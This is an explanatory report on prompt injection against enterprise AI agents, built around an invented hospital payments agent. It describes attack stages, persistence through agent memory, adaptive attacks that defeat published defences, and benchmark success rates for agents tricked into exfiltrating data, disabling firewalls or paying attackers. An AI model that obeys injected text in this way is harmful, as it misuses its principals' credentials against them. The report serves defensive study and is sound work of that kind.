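# Prompt injection and sandboxing for enterprise AI agents with email, payment and terminal access in regulated sectors

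## What an enterprise agent is and what access it holds

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. Hospitals, banks and other companies in regulated sectors have begun to connect agents to their mailboxes, payment accounts and computer terminals, so that one piece of software can handle an invoice or a bug report from start to finish. An outsider who gets text to the agent, for instance in an email, may be able to change what it does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The agent then acts with permissions the company granted, so the potential damage depends largely on what the agent can access. Companies try to contain the damage by isolating the software, keeping outsiders' text away from powerful tools and requiring people to approve risky actions.

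The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of large AI developers), gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The tools distinguish an agent from a chatbot that only answers questions.

### The loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a surrounding program, called the harness, to open a mailbox or move money. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model reasons at each step while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and ends the loop.

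The context is all the input the model has when it chooses its next action. It includes the company's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, a pattern that InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes as common to all agents. A tool call is a structured text request that has no effect until the harness carries it out. It names a tool, such as "send email", and fills in the fields that tool requires, such as the recipient and the body of the message.

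The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again, so the context grows with every step. Each model has a context window, a limit on the total text it can read and write in one run. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. Harnesses drop or summarise older material to stay within the limit. Some also keep a memory, meaning notes that persist from one session to the next, so a sentence from an email that arrived in March can reappear in the context in June.

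The company's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model as parts of the same text, and this mixing matters more for security than the text's length.

### A hospital's accounts-payable agent

The example throughout this report is an invented hospital group. Its accounts-payable department runs an agent that reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices. The agent pays small bills by company card and larger ones through the bank's web portal. It also has a terminal, a window for typed commands, where it runs scripts that check invoices against the hospital's records. Some of those records contain patient data. For example, a manufacturer of hip implants bills for each device that surgeons use, and the agent can check such a bill only by looking up the operations.

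One morning's work might go like this:

1. A scheduler starts the harness, which assembles the context: the hospital's instructions, the list of tools and a request to process new invoices.
2. The model writes a tool call for unread messages. The harness attaches an access token for the supplier mailbox and passes the request to the mail server, which returns an email from the implant manufacturer with an invoice for £4,180. The harness adds both to the context.
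3. The model writes a command to run the reconciliation script, and the harness runs it in the terminal under an operating-system account. The script takes a database password from a configuration file, looks up the operations and prints two matching records with the patients' names. Those names now sit in the context a few lines below the manufacturer's email.
4. The model compares the records with the invoice and writes a payment call with the payee, the account number and the amount. The harness logs in to the bank portal with the hospital's credentials and submits the payment.
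5. The bank's confirmation enters the context. The model writes another tool call, and the harness sends the manufacturer a payment notice from the hospital's address.
6. The model writes a short report for the finance team in place of a tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

In this set-up, the mailbox token and bank login stay out of the model's context because the harness holds both and adds them to outgoing requests. The database password is less protected because it is in a file on the machine where the terminal runs, and a command the model writes could print that file into the context. Even worse, a careless administrator could paste a password into the agent's instructions, which would put it in the context from the start. Keeping a credential out of the context makes it harder to steal but does not prevent its misuse. Unless the hospital adds another check, the harness attaches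 the bank login to fraudulent payment calls as well as legitimate ones.

The bank and the mail server accept or reject a request based on the credential that comes with it. If the hospital lends the agent an employee's access, the bank's records will show that a named clerk paid the manufacturer. If it gives the agent its own account, an auditor can tell the agent's payments from the clerk's. In either case, the bank cannot tell whether a payment began with the finance team's request or with a sentence in somebody's email. The usual identity standards, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user authorise one program to act on an account in another, were not built for this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, human or machine.

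A firm that gives an agent a credential remains responsible for how the agent uses it. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds financial firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build or buy an AI system, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

### Read, write, spend and execute

We can sort the agent's access into four permissions. Read permission lets it obtain data, and write permission lets it create, change, delete or send data. Spend permission lets it commit the hospital's money. Execute permission lets it run programs.

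With **read** access, the agent can see supplier emails and the records that the reconciliation script uses. Some of this data, such as patient records and card numbers, is regulated, meaning that the law or other binding rules restrict its use or disclosure. Even with read access alone, the agent can do harm, for instance by pulling up far more patient records than an invoice calls for, or by copying patients' names into a report for finance staff who have no reason to see them. If an outside company hosts the model, the names leave the hospital's systems each time the harness submits the context. Reading also brings text written by outsiders into the context.

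**Write access** lets an agent send messages and change stored data. Sending email is the most obvious route to exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. The agent can also deceive people on an attacker's behalf, since its messages come from a genuine hospital address. Changes to stored data may do more lasting damage. If the agent can edit the supplier file and replaces a manufacturer's bank details, later payments will go to the wrong account, including those that a human clerk makes in good faith.

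An agent with payment access can lose money directly by paying a false invoice, paying a true one twice, or paying the right amount into the wrong account. Limits on the card and bank account cap the loss but don't protect the many payments that fall below them.

**Execute** permission is the broadest of the four, because a command can do whatever the operating-system account running it is allowed to do. The agent needs the terminal to run a reconciliation script, but the same access may let it read stored passwords, delete billing records, install software that keeps running after the loop ends, or connect to other machines on the hospital's network. If it can reach the payment system's password, execute permission also gives it spend permission.

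One common way to narrow execute permission is a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a supervised scheme for testing new products. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA has recently received applications for several agentic payment pilots through its regulatory sandbox and AI Lab.

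Permissions are more dangerous in combination. The Frontier Model Forum describes what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can see private data, read text from unvetted sources and send information out. Some propose never letting a single agent do all three. The hospital's agent does all three, and each is hard to give up. For example, if it read mail only from approved senders, it would miss a new supplier's first invoice. The trifecta describes the conditions for data theft and covers payments poorly. The hospital could lose £4,180 just because its agent can read a stranger's invoice and pay it, even if no private data is involved.

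The older and more general answer is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should get only the access a task requires. For example, the reconciliation script could return "match" or "no match" instead of the patients' records, since the payment depends only on that result. The bank portal could reject payments to payees whose details the finance team has not verified. The mailbox token could grant access only to the supplier mailbox.

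A stricter version would grant each permission only for a specific task and withdraw it immediately afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open research question and concedes that it is hard to apply to recurring jobs, which are a large part of what people want agents for. The hospital's agent, for example, runs every morning. However much the hospital restricts the agent's access, an agent that pays invoices must be able to make payments, so it will always be able to do some harm.

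### How many firms have deployed agents

On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI use, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year.

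That 80% amounts to about 84 firms. The *PRA Regulatory Digest* (2026), a bulletin from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's banking supervisor, announced the survey as voluntary and open until 31 July. Firms with AI projects to describe probably had more reason to take part, which would push the figure up. Legal 500 cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. The rise in AI use from 75% in 2024 also needs careful interpretation because both the respondents and the questions changed.

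The 80% figure counts each firm once, so a small insurer with one coding assistant has the same effect on it as a bank with hundreds of agents. The survey's ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Surveys in Hong Kong produced much lower numbers in the same year. In July and August, the securities regulator there surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates. It found that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. A research centre of the city's Academy of Finance collected data between January and July and put use at 13% and planned use at 56%, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The regulator's figure for use is more than twice the research centre's, which suggests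 that the result depends heavily on who is surveyed, and perhaps on what respondents count as an agent. All these figures concern finance, so they do not show how many hospitals run agents.

Most of the British firms' agent deployments support decisions that people make and carry out. Among full-survey respondents, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. These categories overlap. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. For AI systems in general, DIGIT reports that 94% of firms had policies, principles or standards, but only around half did ongoing monitoring and around half tested for leakage. Firms also understood their own systems much better than third-party ones. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on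 deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, compared with 24% for third-party systems.

Productivity and coding agents were the most common types among respondents. Coding agents like Codex routinely run commands, so execute permission is probably already widespread. Automated customer communications were less common, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes.

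The hospital's agent does ordinary work by these standards, but its bank login is unusual. Worldwide, four of the five most common uses of AI in finance are back-office functions, with process automation first at 79%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

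## What prompt injection is and why it persists

Prompt injection occurs when someone without authority gets text into a model's context and the text changes what the model does. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in something the agent reads for its task, such as an email, a web page or a file. At the hospital, only finance staff and a scheduler can give requests to the accounts-payable agent, but anyone who knows the supplier mailbox's address can write to it, so indirect injection is the greater worry. Indirect injection also takes less effort per victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned web page can affect every user whose software retrieves it.

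### Jailbreaking, phishing, data poisoning and error

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it when they mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model (reposted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

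The difference matters because safety training targets harmful requests, while an attacker can ask the hospital's agent to do its ordinary job. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but this agent is supposed to pay invoices and send emails. Brodt and colleagues note that an injection may not need a jailbreak if it asks for something the model would do anyway.

Phishing deceives a person, but the same email can also target an AI agent that reads that person's mail. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that attackers could put malicious text in phishing emails to make agents download malware.

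Data poisoning usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, so the defect is present before the hospital switches the agent on. However, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, treats poisoned training data as a "supply-chain" form of prompt injection.

Ordinary model error involves no attacker. For example, an agent might misread £4,180 as £41,800 and pay the larger amount. An investigator would need a log of the agent's context to tell such a mistake from an attack.

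### Three hard cases

The definition depends on authority, which is often unclear in an accounts department. Suppose a genuine supplier emails a hospital to ask that payments go to its new bank account. The supplier can request the change but has no power to approve it. If the agent passes the request to the finance team, as the hospital has told it to, nothing has gone wrong. If the agent instead changes the supplier file because of the email, it has given the email an authority that the supplier lacks. This fits the definition even though there was no attack, and an agent that makes the change for a genuine supplier will probably also make it for a thief posing as one.

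Much of the research sets aside cases where an agent must act on instructions in the text it reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows which parts of its input to trust, and excludes tasks in which it must follow instructions it finds in data. Wang and colleagues found that many defences and benchmarks largely overlook what they call context-dependent tasks, where the agent is allowed to choose its actions based on what it reads. This omission makes defences that ignore outside text look better than they are, because an accounts-payable agent, for example, could not pay anyone if it ignored suppliers' text.

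An email can also mislead an agent without giving it an order. A supplier that bills a hospital for six implants after delivering five has committed ordinary invoice fraud. An agent that pays the bill is still doing the job the hospital gave it, but with bad information, and a clerk might well have paid too. A false claim about the hospital's own procedures can make sending out patient records look like a routine step. Such a claim contains no command but has the same effect as one, because it changes the agent's job. A reasonable test is whether the text supplies information for the task or changes the task, though some cases will fall in between.

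The last case is a colleague without authority. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. This counts as direct prompt injection in this report because the user lacks authority, but Chen and colleagues would exclude it, since they assume an honest user. The model interpreted the request correctly, but nothing checked who was asking. Ordinary software can make that check against the user's login, which isn't possible for instructions inside a stranger's email.

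### How the attack got its name

The first known report of prompt injection was private. By its own account, the company Preamble reported the weakness in GPT-3 to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 (*Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, 2022). Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) likewise credits Jon Cefalu with reporting it to OpenAI that May.

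Others had found the attack by the time Preamble went public on 22 September. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence into French, followed an instruction in the sentence instead. On 12 September, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack by analogy with SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases. On 16 September, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably.

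Those early attackers typed their text straight into the software. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could instead plant text in web pages for the software to read. The team used text that human visitors could not see to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read a page, and called this indirect prompt injection. They also listed email as a delivery route and warned that an assistant able to read and send mail could pass the malicious text on to other people's assistants.

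### Why training offers no guarantee

Many security researchers think that developers cannot fully train this weakness away. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text.
2. The model separates them by learned judgement, with no fixed rule to enforce the separation.
3. Attackers can adapt to that judgement.
4. Therefore, training cannot guarantee that the model will ignore an attacker's text.

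SQL injection shows why putting instructions and data in one stream is a problem. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL can copy or delete the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website fixes the structure of the command first, then puts the visitor's text into a slot that can hold only data, so the database never runs that text.

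Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this is because natural language has no grammar that reserves a place for data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also compared prompt injection with SQL injection in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained there that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far. Because nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from data, he thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

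Developers label the parts of the text a model reads, with one marker before the user's message and another before a tool's output. Training teaches the model to give each part a different weight, so the separation relies on **learned judgement**. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels work. They trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity, using identical passages of web text under different labels so that it could learn only the labels' effect. When they applied the classifier to injected text, it assigned the text to the role whose style the text imitated, regardless of the real label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The model seems to judge text largely by its style, which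 an attacker controls.

### The Attacker Moves Second

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that attackers can adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. Earlier tests had found near-zero attack success rates for most of them, but those tests relied largely on fixed lists of known attacks or on weak automated ones. The team designed its attacks around each defence, as a real adversary would.

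In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that change only the wording or layout of the prompt had held known attacks to success rates as low as 1% in the team's own tests, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Four programs that screen text for attacks did little better, with attacks succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the texts that got through were not obviously harmful and made no clear attempt to override the user. Human contestants beat every challenge. In the subset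 of scenarios where people and automated search could be compared, people collectively succeeded in all of them and the search succeeded in 69%.

These numbers come from determined attackers working in favourable conditions. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and try again, whereas a stranger who emails the hospital may never learn what its agent did. A serious attacker could practise on a copy of the same product, but the copy would lack the hospital's own instructions and records. The agent tests used only 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark and excluded its banking tasks, which the team considered relatively unrealistic. The study shows that these defences can fail against a persistent attacker, but it doesn't estimate how likely any particular email is to succeed.

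### The formal version of the argument

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to turn the argument into a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Their standard is that a model's decisions about using tools should depend on what outside text means, not on how it is worded or encoded.

The proof starts with the difficulty of telling where text came from. A model turns text into lists of numbers, and trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping sets of numbers. If the two kinds are equally common, even the best possible test makes errors at the rate

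error = ½ × (1 − TV).

Total variation distance (TV) is 1 when the two sets never overlap and 0 when they are identical. At a TV of 0.9, the best test would mislabel 5% of items. Pant and colleagues then argue that untrusted text feeds into the calculation that chooses the model's actions. Finally, there are endless ways to reword or encode a message, and training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

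The paper concludes that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model, but its proof supports only the weaker claim that training cannot provide a guarantee. An untested wording might or might not work as an attack, and in the paper's own small experiment, two open models refused all five attacks. The weaker claim is still enough for the argument.

In a related result, *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that software that rewrites prompts before a model sees them cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. That proof does not apply to training or to filters that can reject a message. The proof by Pant and colleagues also does not apply to systems in which separate software, outside the model, decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

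### What training can do

Developers have not accepted that training is futile, and they dispute different premises of that argument. One response is **instruction-hierarchy training**, which teaches a model to rank the company's standing instructions above the user's messages and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. This aims to improve the model's judgement, but that judgement is still learned, and findings by Ye and colleagues suggest that a text's style can override the labels the hierarchy depends on.

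StruQ, a defence from 2024, addresses the single stream by giving untrusted data its own type of message. A well-written library prevents the data from closing that message and opening a trusted one. Among training defences, this is the closest to a parameterised query. But the library then joins all the messages into one string, and the model still has to learn what the boundary means. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat StruQ every time.

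In the SecAlign family of defenses, developers insert an unrelated instruction into the data for a harmless task, then train the model to prefer an answer that does the original task over one that follows the inserted instruction. One version, Meta-SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96%.

Chen and colleagues traced the weakness partly to the training method. It rewards the preferred answer but also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which keeps it useful. Unfortunately, the original model follows injected instructions, so the penalty pulls the new model back towards the behaviour that the training should remove. SecPO, their replacement, uses a different target:

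ideal response to the injected input = original model's response to the clean input.

The developers inserted the attack themselves, so they have the clean input and can calculate the target. They also made the training attacks much stronger. For each example, an attacking model searched 240 candidate texts, and the defended model trained on the one that worked best, so the defense adapts as attackers do.

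Given 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks, an adaptive attack succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and on 8.8%, or about seven tasks, against the new model. Scores on nine tests of ordinary usefulness barely changed. The attack differed from the one used in training, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attack it was trained on.

Commercial laboratories also harden their models. Chen and colleagues say OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has several strong proprietary defences. On another benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks on realistic tasks, they found that 20.8% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 7.6% against their own much smaller model. They cite 8.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each model ran in a different harness, so the ranking is uncertain, but some attacks succeeded against all three.

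SecPO is the strongest challenge to the argument among these replies. It makes the attacker's work harder and improves the model's judgement, which is evidence against concluding from *The Attacker Moves Second* that training is worthless. However, the model still receives trusted and untrusted text in a single stream, so there is no guarantee that it will resist an attack. The test conditions also favoured the defence in a way that matters to the hospital, since the model always knew which text to distrust and never had to act on a request in that text. Attacks that resembled the assigned task succeeded more often, at 12.3%, and an attack on an invoice agent would most likely resemble an invoice. In one of those tests, the task was to diagnose a patient, and the injected text asked for a plausible wrong diagnosis. The SecPO model still gave the right diagnosis, while Meta-SecAlign gave the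 wrong one.

### The confused deputy

If somebody can always fool the model, the next concern is what the fooled model can do. Security engineers have long used the term **confused deputy** for a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate privileges on the attacker's behalf.

The Five Eyes guidance illustrates this with a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents begin to treat its output as trusted. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully written requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and discovery is delayed because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

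The attacker in this scenario gets in through a compromised tool, but an attacker who fooled the agent with an email would have the same privileges. Most of the damage happens because the organisation had given a minor tool a path to the payment system and never rechecked whether the agent still needed all its access.

Engineers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software by checking each request against the rights of whoever made it. This check works badly for a language model's payment calls because a call could stem from a clerk's request or a stranger's email. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises companies to limit the harm it can do. He suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

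One simple rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the hospital's agent could only submit an invoice while it was reading the implant manufacturer's email, because that is all the manufacturer could do.

### From first access to lasting control

A single bad payment is only one possible outcome. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering something like malware, which they call promptware, and they divide such an attack into seven stages:

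1. **Initial access.** The attacker's text enters the context, for instance in an invoice email.
2. **Privilege escalation.** A jailbreak gets the model past rules that would have stopped it.
3. **Reconnaissance.** The text makes the model find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. **Persistence.** The text settles somewhere the agent will read it again.
5. **Command and control.** The agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
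6. **Lateral movement.** The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. **Action on objective.** The agent sends out the data, makes the payment or runs the attacker's program.

Attackers can skip stages or combine them. A thief who wants one payment from the hospital might need only the first and the last.

Persistence matters most when an attacker wants lasting control of an agent. In its weaker form, a malicious email can sit in the mailbox until a search happens to bring it back into the agent's context. In its stronger form, the agent copies the malicious text into its memory, and the text may return in every later session, whatever the task. Command and control, in which the attacker keeps sending the agent new instructions, requires persistence and a way for the agent to fetch text from the internet. In an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, instructions in the chatbot's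 memory made it repeatedly check a page on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands.

Brodt and colleagues applied their scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. No case went beyond five. Attackers achieved command and control through the model itself in only two cases, although in several others they used the model to run code and then installed conventional malware. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so the counts show what attackers can do but are weak evidence of how often they do it.

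The later stages also make an attack harder to clean up. If the hospital finds a malicious email, deleting it may not be enough. Staff would have to check the agent's memory, the supplier file and any messages the agent has sent since the email arrived. If the agent ran a command from the attacker, staff would have to treat the machine as compromised.

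## How often attacks are tried and how often they succeed

The hospital's managers would like to know how likely a hostile email is to make their agent misbehave. Security researchers measure this with an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the attacker achieves the goal:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks.

Attack success rates published in 2026 range from 0% to more than 90%. Some models are far more resistant than others, but attacks on the same model can also succeed 4% of the time in one test and 33% in another.

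### What the rate depends on

Testers first have to decide what counts as success. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) count an attack as successful only if the attacker's text affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's specific goal. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar in a public competition for the security firm Gray Swan. According to Gray Swan, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Under that rule, an attack that made the agent pay a thief but left the payment in its daily report would count as a failure, although the hospital would have lost the money.

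Some tests check only the agent's next tool call. According to Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, these tests miss harm that comes several steps later. For example, an agent might open the supplier file, which looks innocent, and change a bank account number three calls after that.

Persistent attackers also succeed more often. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to check each action against the user's request. With these checks in place, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated everyday tasks. Attackers that rewrote their text over around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of persistence,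 because the researchers had picked those 40 tasks as known weak spots.

AgentDojo, from 2024, was for a long time the usual test for new defences. Its stock attacks now fail so often that a near-zero success rate for them is weak evidence that a defence works.

How often attacks succeed can depend more on the task than on the model. SuperAlign reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt success rate was still 57.1%.

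An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each, and published both rates. If exactly one attempt had succeeded in each of 13 environments and none had succeeded elsewhere, the per-attempt rate would have been 13 out of 1,290, or about 1%. The per-scenario rate would have been 13 out of 129, or about 10%.

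### LivePI: live accounts on a real machine

Most benchmarks simulate the agent's mailbox and files. For the LivePI benchmark, released in May 2026, Zhao and colleagues installed the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine and gave it working accounts on Gmail and three chat services, a web browser, access to public code repositories, and a wallet with a small balance of the cryptocurrency Solana. The team controlled all the accounts, but the agent could really send emails and transfer money.

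Each test case combines a place for the attacker's text, a way of presenting it and a goal. The goals were to:

- find wallet information on the machine and email it to an outsider;
- turn off the firewall and automatic security updates;
- download and run the attacker's program;
- forward a summary of private emails;
- transfer cryptocurrency.

Some attacks put the request at the end of an ordinary checklist, and others invented a record of earlier approvals. Only some combinations were feasible, which left 169 cases. A language model judged the results, and the team checked concrete effects such as outgoing mail and transaction records.

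| Location of the attacker's text | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial posts | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
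| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks succeeded every time against every model, at least partly because of how OpenClaw labeled messages. It labeled messages from anyone in the group, even strangers, as coming from the user, whereas it labeled emails and web pages as tool output. Group-chat attacks made up 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. Excluding them lowers that model's attack success rate from 10.7% to 1.9%, but lowers GPT-5.3-Codex's only from 27.2% to 20.1%.

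The overall rates also depend on the mix of cases. Nearly a third of the cases used tutorial posts, which worked against only one model. If the five locations counted equally, the overall rates would range from about 30% to 52%.

The email row is the most relevant to the hospital. The 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 is one successful attack in 50 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 10%. The repository row has only four cases, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a warning about severity, not an estimate of frequency.

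All five models are now out of date. OpenAI, for example, released a much newer model in November, described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the group-chat problem could remain after the models are replaced, because a company that upgrades its model may keep the same harness.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two layers. The first searches incoming text for known injection patterns before the model reads it. The second checks every tool call against fixed rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. These rules depend on the call's contents as well as the tool's name, so they can allow a command that lists files but block one that reads passwords. They can also use a label that marks a session as untrusted once outside data has entered it.

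The defence reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to 0% with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model the team tested this way. The team also gave the agent 123 harmless tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench. The agent made 899 tool calls, and the defence interrupted nine of them (1.00%), holding eight for review and blocking one.

This is a good result for a simple set of rules, but the test was easy. The team wrote seven rules specifically for the resources in its test environment, such as the wallet, and didn't redesign the attacks to get around them. Researchers broke most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* by redesigning attacks in this way. A held call also counts as a stopped attack, so the 0% holds only if the reviewer rejects those calls.

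The 1.00% probably understates how often a company would face interruptions, because many of the tools in the harmless tasks fell outside the custom rules. An accounts-payable agent moves money every morning, so a rule that holds payments would interrupt its normal work far more often.

### FrontierBreach: newer models and harder attacks

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, covers more recent models. PromptArmor took professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems.

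| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap so much that their order could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is unlikely to be chance. Across the original 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. That average excludes Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model, and gives models a careful company would avoid the same weight as those it might buy.

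PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits when the danger looks large. It also promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates against leading models, which suggests that it favoured attacks that work. Favouring them is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

The leaderboard also includes the note "k=5" with no definition beside it. In such tests, k usually means the number of attempts. PromptArmor may have run each case five times and reported the share of all runs that succeeded, which would be a rate per attempt. Or it may have counted a case as a success if any of five attempts worked. If it did the latter and attempts were independent, Claude Fable 5.2's 10.0% would mean about 2.1% per attempt, and Grok 4.5's 91.4% about 39%.

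The published rates all fit a total of 210, but they don't show whether that means 210 attempts (42 cases run five times each) or 210 cases with five attempts each. The hospital should not treat 10% as the chance that one hostile email succeeds.

### What developers report

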